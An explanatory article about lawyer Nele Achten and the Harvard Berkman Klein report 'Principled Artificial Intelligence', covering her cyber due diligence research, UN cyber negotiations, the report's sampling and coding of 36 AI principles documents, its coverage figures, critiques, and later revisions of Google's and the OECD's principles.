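# Nele Achten and the "Principled Artificial Intelligence" report on AI ethics principles

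## Nele Achten's work on technology law and the origin of the report

Nele Achten is a German-qualified lawyer who works on international law and cybersecurity. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020), she and four colleagues compared 36 documents in which governments, companies and campaigners proposed principles for artificial intelligence. They sorted the proposals into 47 principles under eight themes and concluded that a consensus was growing around those themes. The Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a research centre at Harvard University, published the report in January 2020, and readers have since downloaded it nearly 31,000 times from SSRN, a repository for research papers.

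An AI principles document is a text in which an organisation states how people ought to develop, use and govern AI in general. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a conference in California. Google issued its own list in June 2018, after employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, and ruled out building AI for weapons. In May 2019 the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a set of principles together with several non-members. These documents differ in kind, since the Asilomar list is an appeal from a conference, Google's is a company's promise about its own conduct, and the OECD's is a recommendation that governments addressed to themselves.

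The events of 2016 partly explain why so many sets of AI principles appeared between 2016 and 2019. Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), who evaluated a large charitable programme on AI ethics, list several events that shaped the debate. Big technology companies founded the Partnership on AI to recommend good practice. A driver died in the first fatal crash of a car on autopilot. The news organisation ProPublica found racial bias in algorithms that law enforcement used, and misinformation spread on social media around the Brexit vote and the US presidential election. Martin Tisné of Luminate, one of the programme's funders, remembered "a very rapidly moving field that hadn't taken shape at all". This evidence doesn't link any particular event to a particular document, but there was very little law written specifically for AI at the time, and an organisation that wanted to show it had a position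 could publish principles quickly.

### Education and career

Achten came to the subject from another part of technology law. The details of her career come from three short online biographies, all titled *Nele Achten* and several years old, from the University of Exeter, Lawfare and ICT4Peace. Lawfare is an American publication on law and national security, and ICT4Peace is a foundation that works on information technology and international peace.

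According to the University of Exeter, Achten studied law from 2007 to 2012, up to the first of the two state examinations that German lawyers take, spent 2013 and 2014 on an LL.M. (a postgraduate law degree) at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, and took the second state examination in 2016. German lawyers prepare for the second examination with a practical traineeship, which Achten did at the EU's criminal justice agency Eurojust, the German embassy in Colombia and Amnesty International in Berlin, according to ICT4Peace. She then taught constitutional and migration law to law enforcement officers before starting a doctorate at Exeter in 2018.

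In spring 2019 she was a visiting researcher at Harvard Law School and was also affiliated with the Cybersecurity Project at the Harvard Kennedy School. She stayed on as an affiliate of Berkman Klein, where she founded and led a working group on cybersecurity law, technology and policy. She also worked as a research assistant with the Cyberlaw Clinic, a Harvard programme that gives free legal help on technology and social justice. In addition, she was a consultant for Access Now, an international human rights organisation whose texts are among the 36 documents. According to the University of Exeter, she took part in a Sino-European working group on how international law applies in cyberspace in 2019.

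The latest dated item in this record is the January 2020 report. All three biographies describe her doctorate as still in progress, so it is unclear whether she finished it or where she has worked since.

### What states owe each other in cyberspace

Achten's doctoral research asks what states must do to prevent and stop harmful cyber operations (hostile acts against or through computer networks). She looks for gaps in existing international law and tries to develop rules to fill them. She suggests that recognising information technologies as a "common good" could improve protection. She is also interested in how responsibility is divided between states and private businesses, which matters in practice because private companies run so many of the servers and cables.

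According to Lawfare, this research centres on the debate over due diligence. In international law, due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop anyone from using its territory to harm other states. A state that makes a proper effort and fails has not broken this duty. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, trace the idea to arbitrations of the 19th and early 20th centuries over the protection of foreigners. In 1941 the arbitrators in the Trail Smelter case, about fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States, found that a state must protect other states from injurious acts by individuals within its jurisdiction. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary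 to the rights of other states.

Suppose somebody shuts down the computers of a hospital in state A, and investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in state B. The usual way to hold a state responsible is to show that it carried out or directed the attack. That fails here because the attackers rented the servers under a false name and used a virtual private network to hide their location, so state A cannot even tell which country they were in.

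Due diligence would give A a claim that does not depend on knowing who was behind the attack. Once A tells B about the servers, B knows what is happening and must do what a state with its means reasonably can, such as ordering the hosting company to disconnect the machines and keep the logs. If B acts promptly and the attackers move to another country, B has met its duty, even though the hospital is still in trouble. B breaches the duty if it ignores the message for a week, although none of its officials took part in the attack.

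Whether B owes A any of this is contested. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed that a state should not tolerate "internationally wrongful acts" that it knows others are committing from its territory by digital means, but called this a voluntary, non-binding norm. The second edition of the Tallinn Manual (2017), an unofficial study by scholars and practitioners of how international law applies to cyber operations, says the duty already exists. Its Rule 6 treats the duty as customary law, meaning law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding, and applies it to operations with serious adverse consequences for other states. Rule 6 also covers operations by a criminal gang with no state behind it, a case the 2015 norm fits poorly because, strictly speaking, an internationally wrongful act is something a state commits.

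By 2021, Coco and de Souza Dias had identified at least four states that had expressed scepticism about a binding rule: Argentina, Israel, the United Kingdom and, less clearly, New Zealand. The EU, by contrast, had called on every country in April 2020 to exercise due diligence against attackers exploiting the pandemic from its territory.

Coco and de Souza Dias think the argument over a special cyber rule is misplaced, because several older duties already apply to states online by default. These include the Corfu Channel duty and the duty to prevent significant harm across borders, which goes back to Trail Smelter. States must also protect human rights within their jurisdiction and, in armed conflict, ensure respect for humanitarian law and take precautions against the effects of attacks. On this view, B has duties to A whether or not anyone has agreed on a rule called "cyber due diligence".

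The main question is whether general law applies to a new technology by default, unless states exclude it. If it does, the sceptics would have to show an exception. The four doubters matter much more if states must first accept a duty for cyberspace in particular. The default view looks stronger for the Corfu Channel duty, since the court did not limit that duty to mines or to the sea. But this view does not settle how much effort is reasonable, and the fear of an open-ended burden is one reason for states to prefer a voluntary norm.

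### The two UN groups

States debated the law of cyberspace mainly at the United Nations, where the General Assembly voted in 2018 to split the discussion between two parallel groups. Achten (2019) explained this arrangement in *New U.N. Debate on Cybersecurity in the Context of International Security*, published by Lawfare on 30 September 2019. Russia and other countries had proposed an open-ended working group, which any UN member could join. Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had backed a new group of governmental experts, which would include only 25 selected states and hold two consultations for the others. Expert groups had met since 2004, but the last one had failed to agree on a report in 2017.

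Achten pointed out that most countries voted for both groups, although people had often described the two as mutually exclusive. Achten also noted that several opponents of the open-ended group, including the United States, attended its first substantive meeting in September 2019.

Two old disputes came up again there, one of them about humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. China's representative argued that nobody can tell civilian from military objects in cyberspace, compared cyberattacks with nuclear weapons, and wanted the discussion to focus on preventing conflict. The United States replied that agreeing on the law of war would remind states to comply with it and not invite more fighting. Australia called humanitarian law a "plan B" in case prevention fails.

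The delegations also disagreed about whether to negotiate a treaty. Iran, Russia and Syria wanted a new binding agreement, and Russia's representative cited the law of the sea to show that states can accept existing law and still add a convention to it. Most delegations preferred to work out what the existing rules require. Australia's representative feared that a convention would cover only a few cherry-picked areas and leave states with less protection overall.

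Most delegations did agree on starting from the experts' 2015 report, which contains the voluntary norm on the use of a state's territory. This kept due diligence under discussion, but in its weakest form. Achten found it "refreshing" to hear from states outside the smaller group and thought they might soften some long-established disagreements. She also noted that the delegates avoided many subjects, including human rights and the development of offensive cyber capabilities, and asked whether the group would ever deal with non-state actors or emerging technologies.

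The open-ended group adopted a final report in 2021. A successor reached consensus on 11 July 2025, when UN members agreed to replace the temporary groups with a permanent body, according to the Stimson Center. All 193 member states met in New York in March 2026 to launch it. Binding Hook's *From launch to delivery, the UN’s new cybersecurity mechanism faces old divides* (2026) describes the launch as a milestone after more than 25 years of mostly ad hoc talks. Two months later, Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart judged in *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (2026) that Russia was winning on procedure and that democracies needed their own agenda.

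### How the report came about

The AI report began at the Cyberlaw Clinic, where Jessica Fjeld was assistant director. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), Fjeld recalls that in early 2018 she seemed to hear of a new set of principles every other day, and kept them in "a clutter of open browser tabs and printouts". She noticed the same vocabulary recurring but could not tell how similar the documents were or which were the outliers, so she wanted a yardstick for comparing them.

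On 7 June 2019 the clinic released a draft chart. In the announcement, *Introducing the Principled Artificial Intelligence Project* (hhilligoss, 2019), Hannah Hilligoss explained that the team wanted to know whether the documents diverged widely or had enough in common to suggest emerging norms. The team also wondered whether documents that spoke of ethics differed in content from those that drew on human rights law. Berkman Klein had already run a project on AI and human rights.

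The draft covered 32 documents, with up to 80 pieces of information about each, such as who issued it, when, and for what audience. It already included all eight themes of the final report. Hilligoss invited readers to send comments through a form and promised the finished chart, the dataset and a white paper for that summer. The white paper, which took longer than promised, is dated 15 January 2020, was posted on SSRN on 14 February, and covers four more documents than the draft.

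Berkman Klein ran the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative jointly with the MIT Media Lab. By 2017 the Initiative had raised $26 million: $10 million each from Luminate and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, $5 million from the Knight Foundation and $1 million from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. According to Etulain and colleagues, the annual grants to the two host institutions totaled about $14.5 million, and Berkman Klein's ran from 2017 to 2019. They list the aggregation of AI principles among the academic grantees' activities, so this money probably helped pay for "Principled Artificial Intelligence", but they do not name the project, so this is not certain.

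Fjeld was the lead author. Achten is the second author, with affiliations at Harvard Law School and Exeter. SSRN lists Hilligoss and Madhulika Srikumar as Harvard law students, Hilligoss also with a Berkman Klein affiliation, and Adam Nagy worked at Berkman Klein. Achten visited Harvard in the months just before the draft chart came out, so she probably joined while the team was still putting it together. The University of Exeter says only that she participated in "a mapping exercise of AI principles", and the findings are credited to all five authors jointly.

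## How the 36 documents were chosen and coded

Fjeld and four co-authors included only declarations about AI in general. They left out laws, texts on a single technology such as facial recognition, and reports that only describe the state of the field. They also left out national strategies that only call for someone to write principles, but kept those that contain principles, such as India's 2018 discussion paper.

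Because of these exclusions, the results leave out any country that dealt with personal data through legislation and never issued a declaration, as well as any campaign group that wrote only about facial recognition.

### Choosing for influence and variety

The team used purposive sampling, which means they chose documents deliberately, in this case for influence and variety. They did not try to collect every document that met the definition or draw a random sample. They kept the number manageable because they wanted to show the documents side by side in one chart. To find candidates, they searched the web, followed citations and asked people around the Berkman Klein Center for suggestions. They could work with texts in five languages. The 36 documents come from governments, intergovernmental organisations, companies, civil society groups and multistakeholder initiatives (bodies that bring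 several of these together).

Nobody can estimate from this purposive sample how common a principle is among all AI principles documents. If 80% of the 36 contain a principle, the share among all documents could be much lower, because the ones the team left out tend to be less influential and may well be shorter or narrower. But purposive sampling suits the question of what the prominent documents have in common. A random sample of 36 could easily have missed the OECD's text, which dozens of governments adopted, and included several similar lists from small firms.

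### The 47 principles

In hand coding, a person reads a text and marks each passage that matches a label on a list. The team built its list by reading roughly the first twenty documents, noting what the writers called for, and merging close equivalents until 47 labels remained, which they call principles. One team member then coded each document against the list. The team also sorted the 47 principles into eight themes of very different sizes.

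| Theme | Number of principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 8 | consent; right to erasure |
| Accountability | 10 | impact assessments; ability to appeal |
| Safety and security | 4 | security by design; predictability |
| Transparency and explainability | 8 | open source data and algorithms; regular reporting |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | 6 | equality; inclusiveness in design |
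| Human control of technology | 3 | human review of automated decisions; ability to opt out |
| Professional responsibility | 5 | accuracy; scientific integrity |
| Promotion of human values | 3 | access to technology; human flourishing |

Each document had one coder, so the result depends on how that person read it. Researchers often check for this by having two people code the same texts separately and calculating how far they agree beyond chance. Fjeld and colleagues report no such test. With 36 documents and 47 labels, the team had 1,692 yes-or-no decisions to make. Many must have been easy, such as whether a paragraph headed "privacy" is about privacy. But "fairness", "equality" and "inclusiveness in impact" are separate labels, and two careful readers could well sort the same sentence differently.

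### A test case: the right to erasure

The team applied a stricter rule to principles with "right" in their name, marking them only where the text states a right or an obligation. A general remark about deleting data, for example, did not count as "right to erasure", which means a person's enforceable claim to have data about them removed.

"Principled Artificial Intelligence" discusses four documents under this heading but gives its frequency as 6%, which is two of the 36 documents. Four would be 11%. The strict rule could explain the gap if two of the four mention something like erasure without making it a right.

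Two of them are Chinese texts from 2019 that fit this description fairly well. A group led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences drafted the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, whose passage on informed consent states that "reasonable data and service revocation mechanisms should be established" to protect users' rights and interests in unexpected circumstances. The other text comes from a national committee of experts. Its privacy section, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), includes the instruction to "improve personal data authorization and revocation mechanisms".

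Neither text gives anyone a right to erasure. Revoking permission is different from erasure, because it can stop a company from using a person's data in future while the company keeps the copy it already has. A strict coder would therefore leave both texts out, reducing the count to two.

This is probably what happened, but the word "obligation" in the rule leaves some doubt, because "should be established" can be read as a duty on somebody. In the Chinese Academy of Sciences' English version of the committee's text (2019), the mechanisms also "should be established and updated", so a coder could reach a different answer depending on the translation. The coded data would settle the question. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic promised in 2019 to publish the dataset, but in the final report the authors only invite readers to request access.

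Two disputed decisions could double the figure for a principle this rare, but they would matter much less for a principle that the team found in 25 documents.

### Coverage and dot size

Fjeld and colleagues use two measures, one of which is a theme's coverage, the share of the 36 documents that contain at least one of its principles. A brief mention is enough for a document to count. In the Beijing principles, a single sentence under the heading "Be Ethical" mentions fairness, discrimination and bias, transparency, explainability, predictability, and systems that people can trace, audit and hold to account. Because the team places predictability under safety and security, this sentence includes principles from four of the eight themes.

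Coverage also depends on how many principles the authors put into a theme. If every principle had an independent one-in-five chance of appearing in any given document, a theme with three principles would have a coverage of 49% (1 − 0.8³) and a theme with ten would have 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰), even if the documents' writers cared equally about both. Real principles are not independent, since someone who writes about one aspect of privacy usually writes about others too, so the actual effect is probably smaller. Still, accountability has ten principles and human control of technology has three, which may explain some of the difference in their coverage.

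The other measure determines the size of the dots in the project's wheel-shaped chart. Each document has a spoke and each theme has a ring, and the dot where they cross grows with the share of the theme's principles that the document contains. A document with two of the three principles on human control gets a dot for 67%. If it also has five of the ten on accountability, it gets a dot for 50%, which is smaller even though it represents more principles. Readers can therefore compare dots along one ring, for instance to see which documents treat privacy most broadly, but not between rings. A passing clause counts as much as a whole chapter, so a large dot doesn't necessarily mean that the document emphasizes the theme.

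### Two larger surveys

Other researchers tried to collect as many documents as they could. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a search protocol from systematic reviews of medical research. They first found 27 documents through four web pages that collect links to AI guidelines. Then they ran six search phrases through Google, logged out and with cookies deleted so that their earlier searches would not influence the results, and screened up to 200 results for each. This added 28 documents. They found another 17 through the texts and reference lists of the documents they already had, and 12 more by watching for new publications until 23 April 2019, for a total of 84.

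Jobin and colleagues also coded their documents differently. One researcher tagged every relevant passage without a fixed list, which produced 3,457 tags, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped these into 11 principles. Five of the 11 appear in more than half of the documents: transparency (73 of 84), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No principle appears in all 84. Jobin and colleagues saw convergence emerging around these five, but found that the documents differed on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to put them into practice.

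Jobin and colleagues' coding is not clearly more reliable. They write that two researchers coded the documents independently, but also that one researcher did all the initial tagging. Their methods section contains no agreement score either.

Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, gathered 200 documents from 37 countries, using two public inventories and their own web searches. Each team member coded a share of the documents, and then one person reviewed them all. Having a single reviewer makes the coding more consistent, but that person's bias can affect every entry. They identified 17 principles and published their data and code. They criticise Fjeld and colleagues for the small sample and for not releasing the dataset in a form that allows replication. But they consider the Harvard report's close attention to how documents define the same principle differently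 one of its standout strengths, and recommend doing the same on a larger scale.

Privacy shows how much the choice of documents matters. It appears in 97% of the Harvard sample but only 56% of the 84 documents studied by Jobin and colleagues. Corrêa and colleagues collected 137 descriptions of privacy from their 200 documents, or about 69% if each came from a different document. A wider search is a more likely explanation for the low figure than stricter coding, because Jobin and colleagues counted references to privacy and to personal or private information in general. A wide search picks up many short or specialised texts that a team looking for influential declarations would skip. If that explains the gap, near-unanimity on privacy is a feature of the prominent documents and not of the whole field.

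The wide searches therefore better show how common a principle is, at least among documents that are online and in a language the researchers read. Their categories are too coarse for other purposes, such as finding out whether any document demands a right to erasure. Both larger surveys put everything about personal data into a single category, so that question requires the 47 principles. The Harvard chart also lets a reader look up what a particular document covers. The open data of Corrêa and colleagues is more useful for comparing groups. They found, for example, that private companies most often advocate reliability (87.5%), while civil society groups most often advocate fairness (88.2%).

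### Missing countries and missing labels

None of the 36 documents is from Africa, which Fjeld and colleagues acknowledge. A longer search would probably not have found many. Jobin and colleagues found no document from an individual African or South American country, and Corrêa and colleagues found just one from Africa among 200. However, Corrêa and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Kiemde and Kora showing that 17 of the African Union's 55 members have data protection and privacy legislation. The Harvard team excluded laws, so some of this gap comes from their definition of a principles document.

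In other cases the researchers' languages seem to matter more. Jobin and colleagues included texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and they list no document from China. The Harvard sample is smaller but represents China better. Two of its Chinese texts came out after Jobin and colleagues' search had ended, but a third, a white paper on AI standards, dates from 2018.

Another problem is that the team drew its list of principles from the documents it read first, which were mostly from the United States and the EU. Writers elsewhere sometimes had concerns that the list did not cover. For instance, the Japanese government's principles include one on fair competition, which says that a country where AI resources are concentrated must not exploit its dominance to collect data unfairly or infringe the sovereignty of others. No label fitted this, so the team coded it as "access to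 technology" and conceded that the list might have been different if it had read the Japanese text earlier. Corrêa and colleagues, who also started from a list but revised it after a first reading of all 200 documents, have a category for cooperation, fair competition and open source.

"Principled Artificial Intelligence" lists the environment as one of the ten principles under accountability, not as a separate theme. It therefore has no ring in the chart, and a document that mentions it adds to the coverage of accountability. The subject's rarity supports this choice, since Jobin and colleagues found sustainability in only 14 of their 84 documents. But a separate theme would have let readers see at a glance how few writers had addressed the subject.

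The team counted one text twice. In June 2019 the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed principles identical to the OECD's, and both versions are among the 36 documents. Counting both is defensible because the G20 includes China, India and Russia, which don't belong to the OECD. Merging them would also change the figures only slightly. A principle that appears in 18 documents, including both of these, would fall from 50% to 49%, and one that appears in four would fall from 11% to 9%. But the two entries are weaker evidence of a growing consensus than two independently written texts would be, because the G20 governments endorsed wording that already existed.

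## The eight themes and how much agreement they show

The "growing consensus" that Fjeld and colleagues describe rests on the high coverage of the eight themes.

| Theme | What the documents ask for | Coverage | Documents (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and non-discrimination | AI that avoids bias and includes people | 100% | 36 |
| Privacy | respect for personal data and some say over its use | 97% | 35 |
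| Accountability | someone who answers for the effects of AI, and remedies for harm | 97% | 35 |
| Transparency and explainability | systems that people can inspect and understand, and notice of when they are in use | 94% | 34 |
| Safety and security | systems that work as intended and resist attack | 81% | 29 |
| Professional responsibility | care and integrity from the people who build AI | 78% | 28 |
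| Human control of technology | important decisions that stay subject to human review | 69% | 25 |
| Promotion of human values | AI that serves human well-being | 69% | 25 |

Every document addresses fairness, and all but one address privacy. Even the two least common themes appear in more than two thirds of the documents. But the documents differ a good deal on what these themes require, which fits VentureBeat's description of the project as an attempt to extract "consensus, if not clarity".

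### Four disagreements

Suppose a bank's software refuses someone a loan, partly because of their payment history, and the applicant thinks the bank should never have used that data.

IBM's principles support the applicant because they would let users always control which data a system uses. The German government's AI strategy also favours control over personal data but balances it against other interests, which here might include the bank's interest in knowing whether people repay their debts. Both texts come under the principle "control over the use of data", yet they could lead to opposite outcomes for the applicant. Part of the difference may come from who wrote them, since a company can make an absolute promise about its own products, while a government also has to consider tax records and hospital files.

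The documents disagree about whether the software's developer should have to compensate the applicant if the refusal was a mistake and the applicant lost a house because of it. India's 2018 discussion paper favors a negligence test over strict liability, which would make the developer pay even if they had taken reasonable care. Other texts leave the question open. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that everyone who plays an active part in an AI system's life cycle should be "accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems" according to their role, but it doesn't specify who compensates whom.

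The applicant might also want a person to review the refusal. Some documents call for human review of all automated decisions, and others only of significant ones. A loan refusal would probably qualify under both. Offering review of every automated decision would be very expensive, because it would include spam filtering and the order of search results. Reviewing only significant decisions costs less, but somebody has to decide which ones are significant, and a company has an interest in counting as few as possible.

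Finally, the applicant might have preferred to keep the software out of the decision. Only three documents, or 8%, include a principle on opting out of automated decisions. Opting out is a stronger protection than review, because a reviewer who has seen the software's answer may be inclined to confirm it.

The disagreement between IBM and Germany over data control is stronger evidence against a consensus than the lack of support for opting out in the other 33 documents. Users can't have absolute control over their data if that control must also be balanced against other interests. The 33 documents mostly don't mention opting out, and their writers may never have considered it.

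### How many principles a typical document contains

A document counts as covering a theme if it includes even one of the theme's principles, so many documents can cover a theme without treating it in detail. Readers can check this using the published figures for individual principles.

The percentage for each principle is the share of the 36 documents that contain it. The percentages for all 47 principles add up to about 1,680%, so the documents contain an average of about 16.8 principles each, or 36% of the list. The coders marked a principle as present about 605 times in 1,692 decisions.

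Privacy appears in 97% of the documents, but the average document contains only about 2.2 of the theme's eight principles. This average comes from adding the percentages of documents that contain each principle, which total about 220%. Fjeld and colleagues publish the percentages but do not add them up.

The percentages of documents covering each theme add up to 685%, so the average document covers nearly seven of the eight themes. It contains about two and a half principles from each theme it covers, out of almost six in the average theme.

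To estimate what coverage would be without any particular agreement on themes, suppose that principles appear independently of each other, as in the earlier one-in-five example, but with the actual average chance of 36%.

| Theme | Principles | Coverage if principles were scattered at random | Published coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 10 | 99% | 97% |
| Privacy | 8 | 97% | 97% |
| Transparency and explainability | 8 | 97% | 94% |
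| Fairness and non-discrimination | 6 | 93% | 100% |
| Professional responsibility | 5 | 89% | 78% |
| Safety and security | 4 | 83% | 81% |
| Human control of technology | 3 | 73% | 69% |
| Promotion of human values | 3 | 73% | 69% |

The match is surprisingly close, with only fairness and professional responsibility differing from the random figure by more than four points. Coverage of 97% is therefore weak evidence of consensus on its own, since writers who each chose about a third of the list, with no agreement on which third, would produce similar numbers. The match does not show that organisations chose their principles at random, because two opposing effects may roughly cancel out. Some principles are far more common than others, which raises coverage, and related principles tend to appear together, which lowers it.

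The evidence of real agreement is stronger for fairness, because its coverage is higher than the random figure and all 36 documents include it. Still, a theme with an expected coverage of 93% would appear in all 36 by chance about 7% of the time, and Jobin and colleagues' wider search found documents that omit fairness.

The 36% isn't a sign of conflict, because leaving a principle out isn't the same as opposing it. A defender of the consensus could add that 47 principles is an unfair standard, since some are mainly relevant to governments and others to engineers, and nobody expects a one-page list from a company to mention the right to erasure. But this defense also implies that the agreement is limited, and that the writers mostly agree on which subjects a statement about AI ought to mention.

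When the Berkman Klein Center asked about the main takeaways, Fjeld pointed to a "convergence around general themes". This is a more modest claim than agreement on rules, and it fits the coverage figures better.

### The "normative core"

Fjeld and colleagues observe that the more recent documents tend to cover all eight themes. They suggest that the themes may therefore be the "normative core" of an approach to AI ethics and governance based on principles, meaning the part that anyone using the approach would be expected to accept. They claim this convergence only for the communities that write such documents.

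The evidence for a trend toward covering all eight themes is thin. "Principled Artificial Intelligence" charts each document's themes, but it does not report how many documents covered all eight in each year or test whether the increase could be due to chance. From the coverage figures alone, the number of documents covering all eight could be anywhere from zero to 25. Eleven of the 36 documents omit human control, so at most 25 can be complete, and there are 41 omissions across the eight themes, enough for every document to have at least one. The period is also short, since the wave of documents only began in 2016.

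If the trend is real, it may be because writers became convinced that all eight themes matter. They may also have read earlier lists and added whatever was missing to avoid criticism, or copied those lists outright, as the G20 did with the OECD's text. Or later documents may be longer, with more room to mention each theme in passing. Testing these explanations would require comparing early and late documents of similar length and checking whether the later ones also agree on specific principles such as human review.

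"Principled Artificial Intelligence" warns against assuming that a document with broader coverage is better. Some themes matter more in one setting than in another, and a document written for a particular audience may leave some out for good reason. The report also treats principles as a starting point for governance. It says that principles alone are unlikely to be more than "gently persuasive", and that their effect will depend on the laws, policies and everyday professional practices around them.

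### Whether principles have any force

Critics doubt that AI principles have even a gentle persuasive effect. *From Principles to Process* (Yilma, 2025) compares them with the earlier "internet bills of rights", declarations of people's rights online written by campaigners and sometimes governments. Many appeared after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence and its allies in 2013. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, called for a digital Magna Carta, and the campaign produced a Contract for the Web in November 2019. In Yilma's view, it has since faded into the background, along with most of the others. Brazil passed a law on internet rights in 2014, but this was an exception.

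Yilma expects AI principles to go the same way, for related reasons. Each organisation publishes its own list for its own purposes and rarely discusses it with the others. No recognised body decides what "fairness" means or what to do when transparency conflicts with privacy. Attention then moves to building the principles into products before their meaning is settled, so companies can choose the definitions that suit them. Yilma also thinks the principles lack legitimacy, because people in much of the world had no part in writing them and the writers seldom drew on ideas from outside Western liberal thought.

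Some of this is overstated. Yilma writes that surveys found no guidelines from Africa or Latin America, but Corrêa and colleagues found one from Africa, and the Harvard sample includes Latin American texts. The claim that writers ignore each other is also hard to reconcile with the G20's adoption of the OECD's principles. If writers did ignore each other, their agreement would be independent, which would strengthen the case for a consensus.

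The point about meaning is stronger, and the loan example supports it. A bank could endorse all eight themes and still choose the weakest version of each: balanced control over data, no liability for developers, review of only significant decisions, and no way to opt out.

Yilma's remedy is an "institutional process", a lasting arrangement in which an international body such as UNESCO or the OECD would clarify the principles and include the people left out so far. The article does not explain how this would work. The slow progress of the UN talks on cybersecurity suggests some caution about this proposal.

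The best reply to the critics is that principles can lead to law. Yilma accepts part of this, noting that the European Union published ethics guidelines for AI in 2019, proposed its AI Act in 2021 and brought it into force in 2024. Yilma calls the principles in this case a "temporary way station" to binding rules. The philosopher Björn Lundgren, whom Yilma cites, likewise defends ethical guidelines as "methodologically adolescent", meaning that their faults can still be fixed.

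The OECD's definitions of an AI system and its lifecycle are a similar example. *Evolving with innovation*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that lawmakers and regulators in the EU, Japan and the United States, among others, have adopted them. This is real influence, although the OECD is describing its own success. But the definitions only determine which systems a law covers, and don't specify how a loan applicant should be treated. The OECD concedes in the article that "the Principles alone cannot shape trustworthy AI".

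Principles seem to matter most when an institution with the power to make rules adopts them. Very little stops an organisation from changing principles it writes only for itself.

### Google's revision in 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its 2018 AI principles, which are among the 36 documents. The new version omits the old list of things the company would not do. According to SiliconANGLE (2025) and EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), Google had promised not to develop weapons, certain surveillance systems, or technologies that were likely to cause harm or that undermined human rights. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred to a blog post that did not mention the old promises, according to Fortune (2025).

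Google's blog post *Responsible AI* presents three new tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It gives two main reasons for the update. AI has grown from a research topic into a technology that billions of people use, and there is now a global competition to lead in it. Google believes democracies should win that competition, and it wants companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

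Google still promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", where due diligence means checking for risks. It also says its work will stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and that it will assess whether the benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that Google has replaced firm commitments with vague language.

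This criticism seems right about the form of the promises, whatever one thinks of military AI. An outsider could check whether Google was building a weapon, but would find it much harder to check whether Google had weighed benefits against risks properly, because the company does the weighing and decides which benefits and risks to count.

Google could drop its most concrete commitments and keep much of its coverage of the eight themes. None of the 47 principles is about weapons or surveillance, so the promises that Google's employees had fought for had no separate label. The new sentence on human oversight would count towards the theme of human control of technology.

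### The OECD's revision in 2024

The OECD, by contrast, has added detail. In May 2024, ministers from its member countries revised the principles, partly in response to generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). The OECD now calls for ways to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm. It also asks organisations to deal with misuse and with misinformation that AI amplifies, and refers explicitly to environmental sustainability.

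These principles are not legally binding, and a government that ignores them faces no penalty, but they come with more of an institutional process than Google's. The 47 governments and other jurisdictions that had endorsed them by 2024, including the EU, have made a political commitment to do their best to carry them out. An OECD committee must report on their progress within five years of the 2024 revision and at least every ten years after that. An earlier report led to that revision. This process provides some of what Yilma asks for.

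The revision also shows how much the boundaries between themes depend on judgement. The OECD moved its text on traceability and risk management to the principle on accountability, which it now considers the most appropriate place. It puts the power to override a system under safety, whereas Fjeld and colleagues might have put it under human control. It treats the environment as part of growth and well-being, while they put it under accountability. None of these choices is clearly wrong, but each can change the coverage of a theme even if what the writers want stays the same.

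Most of the additions fit within the eight themes. Misinformation is harder to place, because none of the 47 principles deals with it. The team chose its labels before generative AI was widely used, so anyone repeating the analysis today would probably need new ones.

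## What the report found about human rights

Besides the 47 principles, Fjeld and colleagues recorded whether each document refers to human rights, separately from the eight themes, including the one on promoting human values. Unlike a principle such as "right to erasure", a reference to human rights concerns the basis of a demand rather than its content. For example, one organisation might oppose biased loan software because it is unfair, and another because it violates the applicant's right to equality.

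In 2019, the team asked whether ethics and human rights law lead to different content. Recording each document's basis separately could help answer that question, but the published breakdown is by actor type and does not answer it.

A document counted if it mentioned human rights in general or named a particular legal instrument. Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights*, an earlier Berkman Klein study, describe the main instruments:

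- The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) lists the rights that every person has from birth. It is a non-binding UN resolution, but Canada and many other states believe that the UN Charter, which is binding, obliges them to observe it.
- The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it, with immediate effect.
- The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) is also a binding treaty, but lets states realise its rights gradually, as their resources allow.
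- The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) set out what companies should do to respect human rights. They are not law.

### Which documents refer to human rights

Fjeld and colleagues found a reference to human rights in 23 of the 36 documents (64%), but only five (14%) use human rights as the framework for the whole text. One of the five is Access Now's *Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, whose lead author was Lindsey Andersen. It describes how AI affects human rights, then makes recommendations. Achten has worked as a consultant for Access Now.

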